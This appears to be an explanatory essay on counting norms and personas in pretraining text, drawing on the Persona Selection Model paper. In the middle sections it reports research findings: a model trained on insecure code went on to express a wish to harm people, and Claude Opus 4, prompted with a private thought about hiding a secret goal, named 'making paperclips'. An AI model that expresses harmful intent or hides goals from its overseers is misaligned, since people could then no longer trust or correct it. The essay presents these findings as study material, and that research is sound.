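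A web corpus often doesn't preserve the connection between posts by the same person. Five posts by one user may sit in five documents, some without the user name, and a random sample of documents would rarely include two by the same person. The sample could show that 10% of posts are angry, but populations with very different characters could produce that figure. Everyone might get angry now and then, or a fifth of people might be angry half the time and the rest never.

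Famous fictional characters are even more scattered. Sherlock Holmes appears in the original stories, school essays, film reviews, parodies and jokes about people who notice stains on sleeves. Some of these show him reasoning, while others only describe him. A researcher would have to decide whether all of them, including a parody's bumbling Holmes, count as the same persona.

### What models learn from characters

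*The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), proposes a reason these patterns matter for AI. To predict the next line of a novel or a forum argument, a language model has to represent what the character or writer wants, believes and is likely to do. The paper argues that pretraining therefore teaches a model to simulate many personas, and that further training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to.

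The account treats that training as evidence about the assistant's character. Each response makes some personas more probable, in the same way that angry posts made an irritable writer more probable:

P(persona after training on a response) ∝ P(persona before) × P(response given that persona)

*The Persona Selection Model* cites experiments that fit this account. One model was trained to use old-fashioned names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, giving the number of US states as 38. Another was trained to write insecure computer code and then produced text expressing a wish to harm people. In both cases, the training examples were evidence about who would write such things. Training on the same code did not cause the wider bad behavior when the user's request explicitly asked for insecure code, because writing it was then evidence of following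 instructions.

These results show why it is hard to list the training texts that teach a harmful persona. The code contained no threats, and its effect depended on the request that came before it. Models can also learn a persona from descriptions as well as from examples of its behavior. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to act as Pangolin.

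Marks and colleagues also describe a case in which stories about AI seem to have influenced a model's output. They gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was "making paperclips". This goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and they think it very unlikely that later training had encouraged the model to give it. They recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, especially AIs with traits that fiction rarely shows, such as being comfortable with being turned off.

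In support, they cite experiments in which Tice and colleagues added stories about AI to training text, but those experiments gave much better evidence for the effect of good examples than for the effect of bad ones.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely personas explain what an AI assistant does. Much of their evidence comes from training after pretraining, when a small set of consistent examples can have a large effect. The most common persona in a pretraining corpus may therefore not be the most influential, and we couldn't tell which one is from even a complete count of personas, if one were possible.

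### The case for an inventory

Researchers who think an inventory is possible could start with a narrow question, such as what share of documents contain someone blaming another person for breaking a promise. They would define "promise" and "blame", and have readers record separately whether the author seems to agree. They would then have a language model read a random sample of documents in full, and have people check some of the documents it accepted and some it rejected.

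This is practical when the content is fairly common. If 5% of a random sample of 10,000 documents contained such blame, the sampling error would be about 0.4 percentage points either way. Mistakes by the model and the readers would add to the error, but researchers could measure them. For personas, researchers could read whole novels, or all of a user's posts where a forum has kept the user names, and rate each character or user on a list of traits.

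*AboutMe* is the best evidence here that a narrow definition helps. With clear rules for what counts as claiming a role, its labellers reached high agreement, and a model learned to apply the rules to millions of pages. Careful reading, by a person or a model, can also identify the norm implied in "She left without even saying goodbye".

A developer doesn't need a list of every norm either. A developer worried about dishonesty could study how the corpus depicts lying and ignore table manners. Reporting bias matters less for this purpose too, because the developer wants to know what is in the text. Gordon and Van Durme make a similar point about programs that analyze grammar, which need data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow.

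### The case against

*AboutMe* may have succeeded because the answer was stated on the page. Blame is harder to label. "Well, that was brave of you" may be praise or a reproach, and readers who know the same family might disagree about which. More detailed instructions would probably raise agreement, but partly by telling everyone to resolve doubtful cases in the same way. Researchers can still usefully count such cases, but they have reason to publish the disagreement along with the count, and perhaps to give a range instead of a single figure.

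Nobody has a complete list of norms or personas, which is a more serious difficulty. Moral psychologists use several competing schemes, so the categories in a count depend on which scheme the researcher prefers. Personas can also combine traits freely. Twenty traits that a character either has or lacks allow 1,048,576 combinations, even without differences in how the character talks. For one analysis, Lucy and colleagues kept the 780 roles that occurred at least 1,000 times, a sensible cutoff that nonetheless excludes rarer roles. A list written today could also omit a trait that turns out to matter in next year's model.

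A census of occupations is also incomplete, but it is still useful. A developer can use an incomplete list to learn how common the listed items are, as long as nobody assumes the list covers everything in the corpus.

Norms that nobody mentions are the hardest to measure. Suppose a 300-page novel is full of dinner parties, and no guest ever takes food from a neighbor's plate. The norm against doing so holds on every page, but no sentence expresses it. A reader asked to mark where the norm appears could mark the whole book or nothing, and marking the whole book would also mean marking it for every other norm the guests never break. The norm's prevalence in the novel is therefore either 0% or 100%, depending on what counts as appearing, and better readers or larger samples can't settle which.

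A language model could still learn something from the novel, because the correct next sentence never has a guest stealing a potato. Researchers could test this by prompting the trained model to continue a dinner scene and seeing how the guests behave. The result would reflect all of the model's training, but it wouldn't show how much of the corpus had contributed to what the model learned.
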